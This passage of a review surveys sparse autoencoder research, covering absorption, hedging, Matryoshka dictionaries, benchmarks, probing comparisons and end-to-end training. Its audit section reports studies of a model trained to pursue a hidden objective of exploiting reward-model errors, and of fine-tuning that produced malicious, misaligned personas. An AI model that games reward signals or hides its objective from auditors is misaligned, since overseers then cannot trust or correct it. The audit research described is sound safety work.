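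Most of this evidence comes from spelling, where the hierarchy is unusually strict, since the word "short" always starts with S. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to other families of concepts. If a latent for deception had similar gaps, it would not detect deception reliably, and reading the examples that activate it would not reveal the cases it misses.

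### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but narrow dictionaries have a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has too few latents for two correlated concepts, one latent can mix them to reduce the reconstruction error.

If there is only one latent for the same a and b, and its direction is a, it misses b on 5% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.05. The best single direction, ignoring the constant offset, is proportional to a + 0.24b. It reconstructs "starts with S" slightly less well but "short" much better, and the average error falls to 0.038. In their experiment with these frequencies, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

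Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If two concepts occur together less often than chance would predict, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. A stronger L1 penalty can prevent some positive mixing, but it doesn't help with hierarchies or negative correlations, where mixing doesn't make the latent active more often.

Chanin and his coauthors looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing to train it. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old one should lose that part. They measured how much the old latents' directions changed along the new ones, and subtracted the change along random directions. Hedging was much worse in narrow dictionaries, but even dictionaries with 65,536 latents showed some. In one case, the new latent was for CSS files in web pages, and the old latent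 that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such files.

### The wrong number of active latents

The choice of L0 can cause the same kind of mixing even when the dictionary has enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present in each activation, and trained dictionaries with 50 latents. At an L0 of 11, the dictionary recovered the true features. At an L0 of 18, some latents became mixtures but many stayed correct, and at an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

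With only five latents active, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while one made from the true features had an error of 4.88. In a smaller test, training began from the correct dictionary with L0 slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2, and the dictionary became less accurate.

This undermines the common practice of comparing training methods, including those of 2024, by plotting reconstruction error against L0. If L0 is too low, a correct dictionary scores worse on such a plot than an incorrect one.

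Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of it in the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Mixed latents share components, which makes their directions more similar. In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and performance on more than 100 labeled classification tasks also peaked near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

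I wouldn't treat an L0 of 200 as a general rule. In one Gemma layer, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range, so it is more useful for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one. The first-letter latents of 2024 were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 100, depending on the layer. The best L0 may differ between latents as well as layers.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to prevent absorption. They named their design after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires several prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own:

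loss = sum over prefix sizes m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + auxiliary loss

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the auxiliary loss is the one that revives dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the latents' values once, using BatchTopK.
2. Reconstruct the activation from the first 2,048 latents and record the error.
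3. Add the contribution of the next group and record the error again, continuing until the whole dictionary is in use.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum of the errors.

The early latents appear in every reconstruction, so they tend to learn general concepts. Suppose a prefix contains the parent latent for "starts with S" but not the latent for "short". If the parent is inactive on "short", this prefix reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the parent is active, the error is only 1, so the training loss now penalizes leaving it inactive.

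At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed an average of one latent to track a letter, while the BatchTopK dictionary needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary's latent for female words did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. The Matryoshka dictionary also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still responded to the name.

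The Matryoshka dictionary explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Automated interpretability scores were similar. When the researchers put the reconstructions back into the model, the next-token loss was also similar at higher values of L0. The large drop in absorption seems to justify the small loss of accuracy.

Other reported gains are less certain. Matryoshka dictionaries did well on two SAEBench tests of whether removing a concept's latents leaves other concepts unaffected. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that scores on both tests could get worse as a dictionary trained, and recommended dropping the two tests. He didn't audit the absorption test.

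The design also makes hedging worse, because each short prefix is a narrow dictionary. Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder while hedging adds it, so *Feature Hedging* proposes balancing the two by giving shorter prefixes less weight. In a toy example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix made the two effects nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step to a smaller prefix improved several scores, but no single weight can balance every pair of concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that different training runs will learn the same latents.

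### Tests with known concepts

Researchers can score recovery directly on artificial activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large test of this kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a child can be present only if its parent is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

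Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the features best, despite poor reconstruction. Their latents detected the matching features with an average F1 score of up to 0.88, while probes trained with labels scored 0.974.

Dictionaries that replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, the step-by-step search described earlier, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. As the features overlapped more, these dictionaries explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The search apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations. This gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' preference for a simple encoder.

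Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking in a harder test, reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each dictionary 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

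Differences in how much the features overlap may explain much of the disagreement. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the other active features typically shift the reading of one feature by about 0.44 of a feature's strength. In *SynthSAEBench* the shift is about 0.2. Korznikov's features also had no hierarchy for a Matryoshka dictionary to use.

In both tests, every concept is a single direction by construction, so curved or circular features can't explain the failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the training methods must therefore improve. That seems right for these artificial activations, but nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. We therefore can't use either test to estimate what share of a real model's concepts a dictionary recovers.

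## Tests against random networks and simpler methods, 2025 to 2026

Researchers don't know the true features of real language models, so they can't score dictionaries against them. In 2025 they relied on two other kinds of test. One applies the method to a random network, which has learned nothing, to see which scores stay high. The other uses a dictionary for a practical task with known answers and compares its performance with that of a simpler method. The results led one prominent team to move most of its effort to other work.

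### Transformers with random weights

Bricken and colleagues had made such a comparison in 2023, but only with a shuffled one-layer model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger test of this kind. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using several versions of each model:

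- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of its weights, matching the mean and variance of each original matrix
- the same, but with the original token vectors left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise instead of each token's vector, so the same word looks different every time

A language model wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each dictionary. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the latent activated on those tokens. The score was the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random correctly marked passage above a random incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

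The trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9B had almost the same scores, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. Explained variance was also similar between the two versions in many cases.

This can happen because a random transformer still takes real text as input. Random matrices turn each token's vector into another that is just as distinctive. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse code z but different directions. A dictionary can then find a latent for the word "file", and a description of that latent will be accurate. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs make their inputs sparser, but couldn't tell which effect matters more.

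The two kinds of dictionary did differ in how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens, measured as entropy. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as you would expect if those layers hold more abstract concepts. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

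So dictionaries for trained models contain something that dictionaries for random ones lack, and the automated scores don't measure it. Heap and colleagues don't dispute this. A high score is evidence that a latent tracks a recognizable property of the text, but the model may never have learned to compute that property.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized the dictionary instead. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B in the usual way, then trained three restricted versions. The first had decoder directions frozen at random values. The second had a frozen random encoder, so only the decoder and the thresholds were trained. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

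The soft-frozen dictionaries came close to the fully trained ones on every test, and did at least as well on a test of editing facts. A soft-frozen JumpReLU dictionary explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained version, and a soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary had an interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90.

But 0.8 is a loose limit. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can turn toward it until their similarity reaches 0.6 and stay within this limit. The encoder can also learn freely. Soft-frozen dictionaries are therefore only partly random, and their good scores could reflect real learning.

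The fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison, and most tests showed a difference between them and the trained dictionaries. With JumpReLU, explained variance fell to 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. BatchTopK's score on fact editing fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Only about 30% of the latents with a frozen encoder had an interpretability score above 0.7. The exception was a test of how well the best single latent detects a labeled concept. In one comparison on that test, a frozen decoder matched the trained dictionary at 0.70. Some latents will track a given concept by luck when there are so many to choose from.

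Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They suggest anyone proposing a new design should show it clearly beats these baselines.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues had already argued that no single score is enough. SAEBench combines eight tests, which they ran on more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs:

| Test | What it measures |
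|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from reconstructed activations, at a given L0 |
| Automated interpretability | How well a description predicts when a latent activates |
| Sparse probing | How accurately one or a few latents detect a labeled concept |
| Absorption | How often the latents for a first letter miss words that start with it |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about a thing and leaves others alone |
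| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on, say, gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one category harms only the probe for that category |

In RAVEL, for example, researchers copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say people there speak French.

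Reconstruction is an unreliable guide to quality, because the designs that reconstruct best don't always win the other tests. On Gemma 2 2B with fewer than 100 active latents, the designs ranked clearly on loss recovered, with BatchTopK first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, a variant called p-annealing, and plain ReLU. Yet Matryoshka did best on five of the eight tests at typical levels of sparsity. Gated dictionaries beat p-annealing on loss recovered but did worse on absorption. Plain ReLU had the worst reconstruction, but with more than 200 active latents it was the best at detecting concepts with a single latent.

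Larger dictionaries had more interpretable latents, but most designs other than Matryoshka got worse at removing spurious correlations as the dictionary grew. The best L0 (the average number of latents active per token) varied from test to test, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on tests that Chanin later recommended dropping, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. He also ran each test five times on the same dictionary with different seeds to measure how much the scores varied. In one common setting, the average score on targeted probe perturbation was 0.094, and two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083 before they could be reliably distinguished from a single run of each. For a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 was enough.

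Even the better tests did not reliably distinguish between small design changes, which are what researchers usually want to compare. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka three times each. On nine of his measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the variants with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. This helps explain why researchers keep using reconstruction scores despite their weak connection to everything else.

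### Probing with and without a dictionary

The 113 datasets come from a study that asked whether dictionaries are useful for probing at all. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected yes-or-no tasks such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline made the front page and whether a tweet is happy. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and built each dictionary probe as follows:

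1. Run the training texts through the model and the dictionary, and record the latents at the last token.
2. Keep the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differ most between "yes" and "no" texts.
3. Fit a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum that gives a probability, to those latents.

The competing probes used the model's activations directly, with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers.

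If you try many dictionaries and report the one with the best test result, some will beat other methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by picking the method that did best on validation data for each task, then measuring it on separate test data. They did this once with dictionary probes among the options and once without. With plenty of training data, they picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

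The researchers had expected dictionaries to help more under difficult conditions, where a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data. So they reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. None of these changes gave dictionary probes an average advantage.

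Dictionary probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent didn't activate on the French phrase at all, which a label like "mentions of living rooms" would not indicate.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for dictionary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. This raised the share of tasks on which dictionary probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the simpler probes were still using only the last token. When the simpler probes also used the whole text, through a small attention mechanism, the dictionary probes' share fell to 8.7%.

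The team also compared eight dictionary designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wrote that future kinds of sparse autoencoder might still be useful, but distinguished this from believing that current ones work well.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model toward them. Its 500 concepts came from existing descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so the Gemma Scope dictionary supposedly had a latent for each one. GPT-4o mini wrote example texts, and the methods that learn from labels got 144 examples per concept.

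The simplest of these methods, difference of means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

For steering, a judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. These are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

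| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing latents with labeled examples closed about 90% of the gap in detection between the SAE and the difference of means. Most of the SAE's failure at detection therefore came from poor descriptions, which Wu and colleagues accept contributed to it. However, the SAE with latents chosen this way needed labels and was only about as good at detection as counting words.

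Better labels did not improve steering. The difference of means also performed far worse than prompting, so some of the gap probably comes from steering with a single direction, however that direction is found. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They matched Gemma Scope latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They dropped latents that had little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each. With this selection, steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but didn't match prompting.

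This is good evidence that dictionaries contain many directions that work well for steering. The test isn't quite comparable to Wu and colleagues', though, because they had to steer toward a fixed list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could choose concepts that had a good latent. Their procedure also needs a labeled dataset, which a researcher could instead use to train a direction for the concept.

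### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their attempt to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which needed little compute and worked very well. The team said it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being.

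This experiment was only part of the reason. Other attempts to use dictionaries, including for unlearning, had also failed, and problems such as absorption and missing features had accumulated. The few successes seemed narrow or were all cases of discovering something new. But the company didn't abandon the method entirely. It released the large Gemma Scope 2 collection later that year.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

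Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think the method's main purpose is to make those discoveries. In probing, steering and unlearning, someone names a concept and the method acts on it, whereas in discovery the method has to find the concept. For example, someone who wants to know what popular headlines have in common can't train a probe for it, because they don't yet know what to label.

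They also give a reason to expect the negative results. A dictionary computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information that the activation lacks. A dictionary therefore adds little to a probe trained on enough labeled data, but it does provide a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search.

Their main example is a method for finding patterns in text datasets, which Movva, Peng and others had developed. For headlines, it works like this:

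1. Convert each headline into an embedding (a vector that represents the whole text), and train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors.
2. Find the latents that best predict how many readers clicked.
3. Have a language model describe each of these latents, and turn each description into a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".
4. Have a language model label headlines for that concept directly, and check whether the ones with the concept really did get more clicks.

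The last step doesn't use the latent, so a latent that misses some headlines about protests can still suggest the right hypothesis. A detector with the same gaps would get those headlines wrong. The results on random transformers also matter less here, because the aim is to learn about the text, and a latent can help with that even if no language model ever learned the concept.

This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than simpler methods such as topic modeling, counting phrases or prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Other researchers have used similar methods to compare the outputs of different models. Movva and colleagues applied one to the human judgments that developers use to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to rate responses lower if they emphasized environmental sustainability.

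Peng and colleagues also cite a discovery by Anthropic researchers, who used transcoders to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. They found that a latent for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Changing such latents confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. Researchers could have tested for this with a probe only if they had already suspected it.

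The distinction between detection and discovery explains much of the evidence, but simpler methods can sometimes work for discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find flaws in two of their datasets. A latent for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of those labels were wrong. Another latent showed that, in a collection of human and AI writing, the AI texts were more likely to end with a period. The team then found that it could reach both conclusions with logistic regression.

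Still, the researchers first found these flaws using the dictionary. On the mislabeled sentences, the single latent was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression. A dictionary can show several separate reasons why two groups of texts differ, while logistic regression gives one direction for each set of labels.

### Use in audits

Discovery methods are well suited to safety audits, because the auditors may not know what is wrong with a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when those scores were mistaken. Reward models grade a chatbot's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

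Three teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose unusual behavior. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The game shows that sparse autoencoders can contribute to a successful audit, but the teams may not have needed them, because the training data described the reward models' mistakes.

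OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment relied more on dictionaries. Researchers had already found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the activity of latents before and after such training. Several latents that became more active represented misaligned personas, and the most influential represented toxic characters. Strengthening this latent made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better.

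Researchers did not have to guess in advance that a persona was involved, and the steering experiments tested its role without relying on anyone's description of the latent. Once researchers know about the persona, they can collect examples of it and train an ordinary probe, which the comparisons above suggest will usually be the better detector. Researchers also have alternatives to dictionaries for the search itself, and some audits in 2026 used natural-language explanations of a model's activations.

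## Training the dictionary on next-token prediction, 2024 to 2025

Nearly all the dictionaries described so far were trained to reconstruct a model's activations or MLP outputs, and researchers checked the effect on the model's predictions afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training should preserve the model's output instead. Researchers have since trained dictionaries on prediction in two main ways. An end-to-end SAE has the usual encoder and decoder, but learns to keep the model's predictions unchanged when its reconstructions replace the activations. A Predictive Concept Decoder is instead trained by having a second language model predict the following text from the active latents. Both methods keep the studied model's weights fixed, unlike work that builds concept units into the language model itself.

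### Directions that don't matter to the model

Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second, and later layers use only the second. A dictionary that can represent only one direction minimizes squared error by keeping the first. It explains 94% of the variance but loses all the information that later layers use.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in GPT-2 small. Activations before layer 10 vary more along it than along any other direction, largely because the first token of every text has an extreme value there. At all other positions, the team replaced the value along this direction with one from an unrelated text. The KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01, the smallest among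 the 30 directions with the most variance.

An ordinary SAE still reproduced this direction accurately. Its dictionary had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from the direction, compared with two latents in the same region of a dictionary trained on predictions.

Squared error can be a reasonable guide to how much a dictionary damages a model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that, as a dictionary grows at a fixed L0, the error and the damage fall together along a smooth curve. But the curve depends on the dictionary's design, and TopK dictionaries did less damage than other types with the same squared error.

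### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

Each training step of an end-to-end SAE works as follows:

1. Run the language model normally and record its predicted distribution, p.
2. Run it again with the dictionary's reconstructions in place of the activations at one layer, and record the new distribution, p̂.
3. Compute the loss from the KL divergence between the two distributions and the usual L1 penalty.
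4. Pass the gradient back through the frozen later layers and update only the dictionary.

The loss is

loss = KL(p̂, p) + λ × (sum of the latents' values)

It does not compare the activation with its reconstruction. The KL term is zero only if the reconstruction leaves the model's next-token distribution unchanged, so it rewards preserving the model's predictions rather than improving them. Suppose the model originally gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and the reconstruction changes this to 90% and 10%. If the first token comes next, the next-token loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11, but the KL divergence rises.

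Braun and his coauthors worried that the model might arrive at the same predictions by a different route. A reconstruction could, for example, trigger some calculation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. They therefore tested a variant that also compares the activations at later layers:

loss = KL(p̂, p) + λ × (sum of the latents' values) + β × (average squared error at later layers)

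This variant still ignores the error at the dictionary's own layer, so the dictionary can leave out directions that later layers don't use.

They trained dictionaries of 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small's residual stream at three depths, using about 410 million tokens of web text. For each depth, they compared dictionaries that raised the next-token loss by similar amounts:

| Layer | Trained on | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in next-token loss |
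|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | KL | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | KL and later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Squared error | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | KL | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | KL and later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

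Both kinds of end-to-end dictionary needed at most about half as many active latents as the ordinary kind. At layer 6, for the same L0, they raised the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary dictionary did. Giving the ordinary dictionary more latents or twice as much data hardly helped. The end-to-end dictionaries had a similar advantage in a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories.

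They also considered it an advantage that end-to-end dictionaries used fewer latents overall. This is less convincing because raising the learning rate also reduced that number for every type of dictionary.

### The same predictions by another route

With a dictionary trained on KL divergence alone, the model did reach its output by a different route, and the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. The variant that also matches later layers mostly fixed this, and its errors in the last layers were close to the ordinary SAE's.

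KL-trained reconstructions were also much shorter than the original activations, averaging 31% of their length at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10, compared with over 90% for ordinary SAEs. The model's rescaling before each layer largely compensates for this, but each layer then adds its full-size output to a stream that is too small, so new information gets more weight relative to old information than it normally would.

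Two KL-trained dictionaries with different seeds learned quite different directions. Ordinary dictionaries, and those that also matched later layers, were much more similar across seeds. Many sets of directions can therefore produce nearly the same predictions, and the KL loss alone does little to determine which set a dictionary learns. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find the directions that the model itself uses.

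Braun's team compared automated interpretability scores for ordinary SAEs and the variant that matches later layers, using about 200 latents from each dictionary. At a similar L0, the scores were about the same. At a similar rise in next-token loss, the variant scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The variant had a much lower L0 in that second comparison, which may explain the advantage.

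The variant also showed signs of less splitting. The ordinary dictionary had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "directed by", while the variant had latents for "by" in a broad range of contexts. Some of these fine distinctions may therefore help with reconstruction without mattering much to the model's predictions.

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) addressed the same weakness of squared error with a smaller change. It modified TopK so that the choice of active latents also depends on gradients, which estimate how strongly a small change in the activation would affect the model's output. Directions with small values but a large effect are therefore more likely to be selected. For a given sparsity, these dictionaries preserved the model's performance better, and some evidence suggested that their latents worked better for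 steering.

### A short finish with KL

End-to-end training took Braun's team 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, and the difference can be much larger. An ordinary SAE can learn from stored activations, so researchers can shuffle them, reuse them for several dictionaries, and run the language model only up to the layer they need. KL training needs the whole model at every step. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives the example of training six dictionaries on a middle layer. The extra passes multiply the compute needed to run the language model by four, using all the layers doubles it, and running the model separately for each dictionary multiplies it by six, so KL training can need up to 48 times as much of this compute.

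His alternative is to train on squared error as usual and switch to a mixed loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

For each batch, α is the current squared error divided by the current KL divergence, and it is treated as a constant when computing gradients. This makes the two terms equal, so a 1% reduction in either counts the same. The ratio of the two losses varied from about 50 to 1,000 across models and layers, so without this rule researchers would have to find the right weight by trial and error. The total also stays at the scale of the original squared error, so existing sparsity penalties mostly still work.

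The short finish removed 20% to 50% of the rise in next-token loss. Karvonen compared it with full end-to-end training on 500 million tokens, using TopK dictionaries with 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, the short finish did at least as well as full end-to-end training. With 20, it did worse and was still improving when training ended. With 160, even training on squared error alone was about as good as full end-to-end training.

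Several other corrections gave part of the same gain, including a small extra network placed after the dictionary. Adding one of these after the KL finish brought almost no further improvement. Restricting the finish to a rank-2 update, which can change each weight matrix along only two directions, still gave more than half the benefit. Karvonen concluded that ordinary SAEs share a simple, easily corrected error. At least half of the loss gap remained after the finish, so that error can't account for all of it.

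The effect on the latents is less clear. On SAEBench, the final training stage made plain ReLU dictionaries better at detecting concepts and editing single facts (the RAVEL test), but worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK dictionaries changed less, and their RAVEL scores fell. Fully end-to-end dictionaries did noticeably worse than ordinary ones on RAVEL and absorption, despite similar next-token loss. They may have learned different features that lead to the same predictions, which would fit the disagreement between seeds in Braun's experiments.

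Karvonen suspected that another cause was that end-to-end training can't shuffle activations, so each batch contains many neighboring tokens from the same text. Using 16 times as many texts per batch made little difference when end-to-end training was only a short final stage, but he didn't try this for full end-to-end training. He also pointed out that SAEBench gives higher scores to dictionaries with neatly separated concepts, so a dictionary could score lower because it was more faithful to a model whose concepts aren't neatly separated.

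McDougall and colleagues used the short final training stage for a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, adding a setting for the relative weight of the KL term. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) found that this stage can also improve a model's performance with a transcoder in place.

### A loss lower than the original model's

A low next-token loss can be overinterpreted. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on activations from nine layers of Llama 3.2 1B. For each token, they used only the layer whose activation contributed most to the probability of the correct next token, as estimated by a gradient. With 64 active latents, putting the reconstructions back into the model lowered the next-token loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK dictionary raised it by 0.10.

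Zeng and her coauthors attribute this to the dictionary removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. But their method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, even during testing. They note that the activation comes from an ordinary run without access to the answer, but using the answer to choose among nine layers could in principle lower the loss by as much as ln 9, or about 2.2. A fairer test would choose the layer using the model's own best guess at the next token.

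### The Predictive Concept Decoder

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce wanted an assistant that could answer questions about a model by reading its activations. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, they made the assistant read the activations through a small set of active latents, so that a person could check what an answer was based on. A post about the project's reasoning, *scalable end to end interpretability*, argues that sparse features are useful because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. On this view, the latents don't have to be the model's own features.

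The system has two parts. The encoder resembles that of a TopK autoencoder. The decoder, unlike an SAE's, is an entire language model. It starts as a copy of the model under study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and has a small set of extra trainable weights called a LoRA adapter. Training needs only ordinary web text:

1. Take a passage and divide it into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each.
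2. Run the original model on the prefix and middle, and record its activations at layer 15 for the middle tokens.
3. For each middle token, compute 32,768 latents, keep the 16 largest, and convert them back into a vector.
4. Give the decoder these 16 vectors in place of ordinary token vectors.
5. Have it predict each suffix token from the vectors and the suffix tokens so far.

If a is the activation for one middle token, the vector for that token is

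a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

and the training loss is

loss = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, a′₁, …, a′₁₆)

where sₜ is the suffix token at position t, p is the decoder's predicted probability, and the sum covers all 16 suffix tokens. Training adjusts the encoder, W_emb and the adapter together. Nothing in the loss requires a′ to resemble a.

The decoder doesn't receive the text of the prefix or the middle, so all its information about them has to come through the latents. The middle activations can also carry information about the prefix, because the original model processes that text too. Because the encoder doesn't receive the suffix, it has to pass on information that is useful for many possible continuations.

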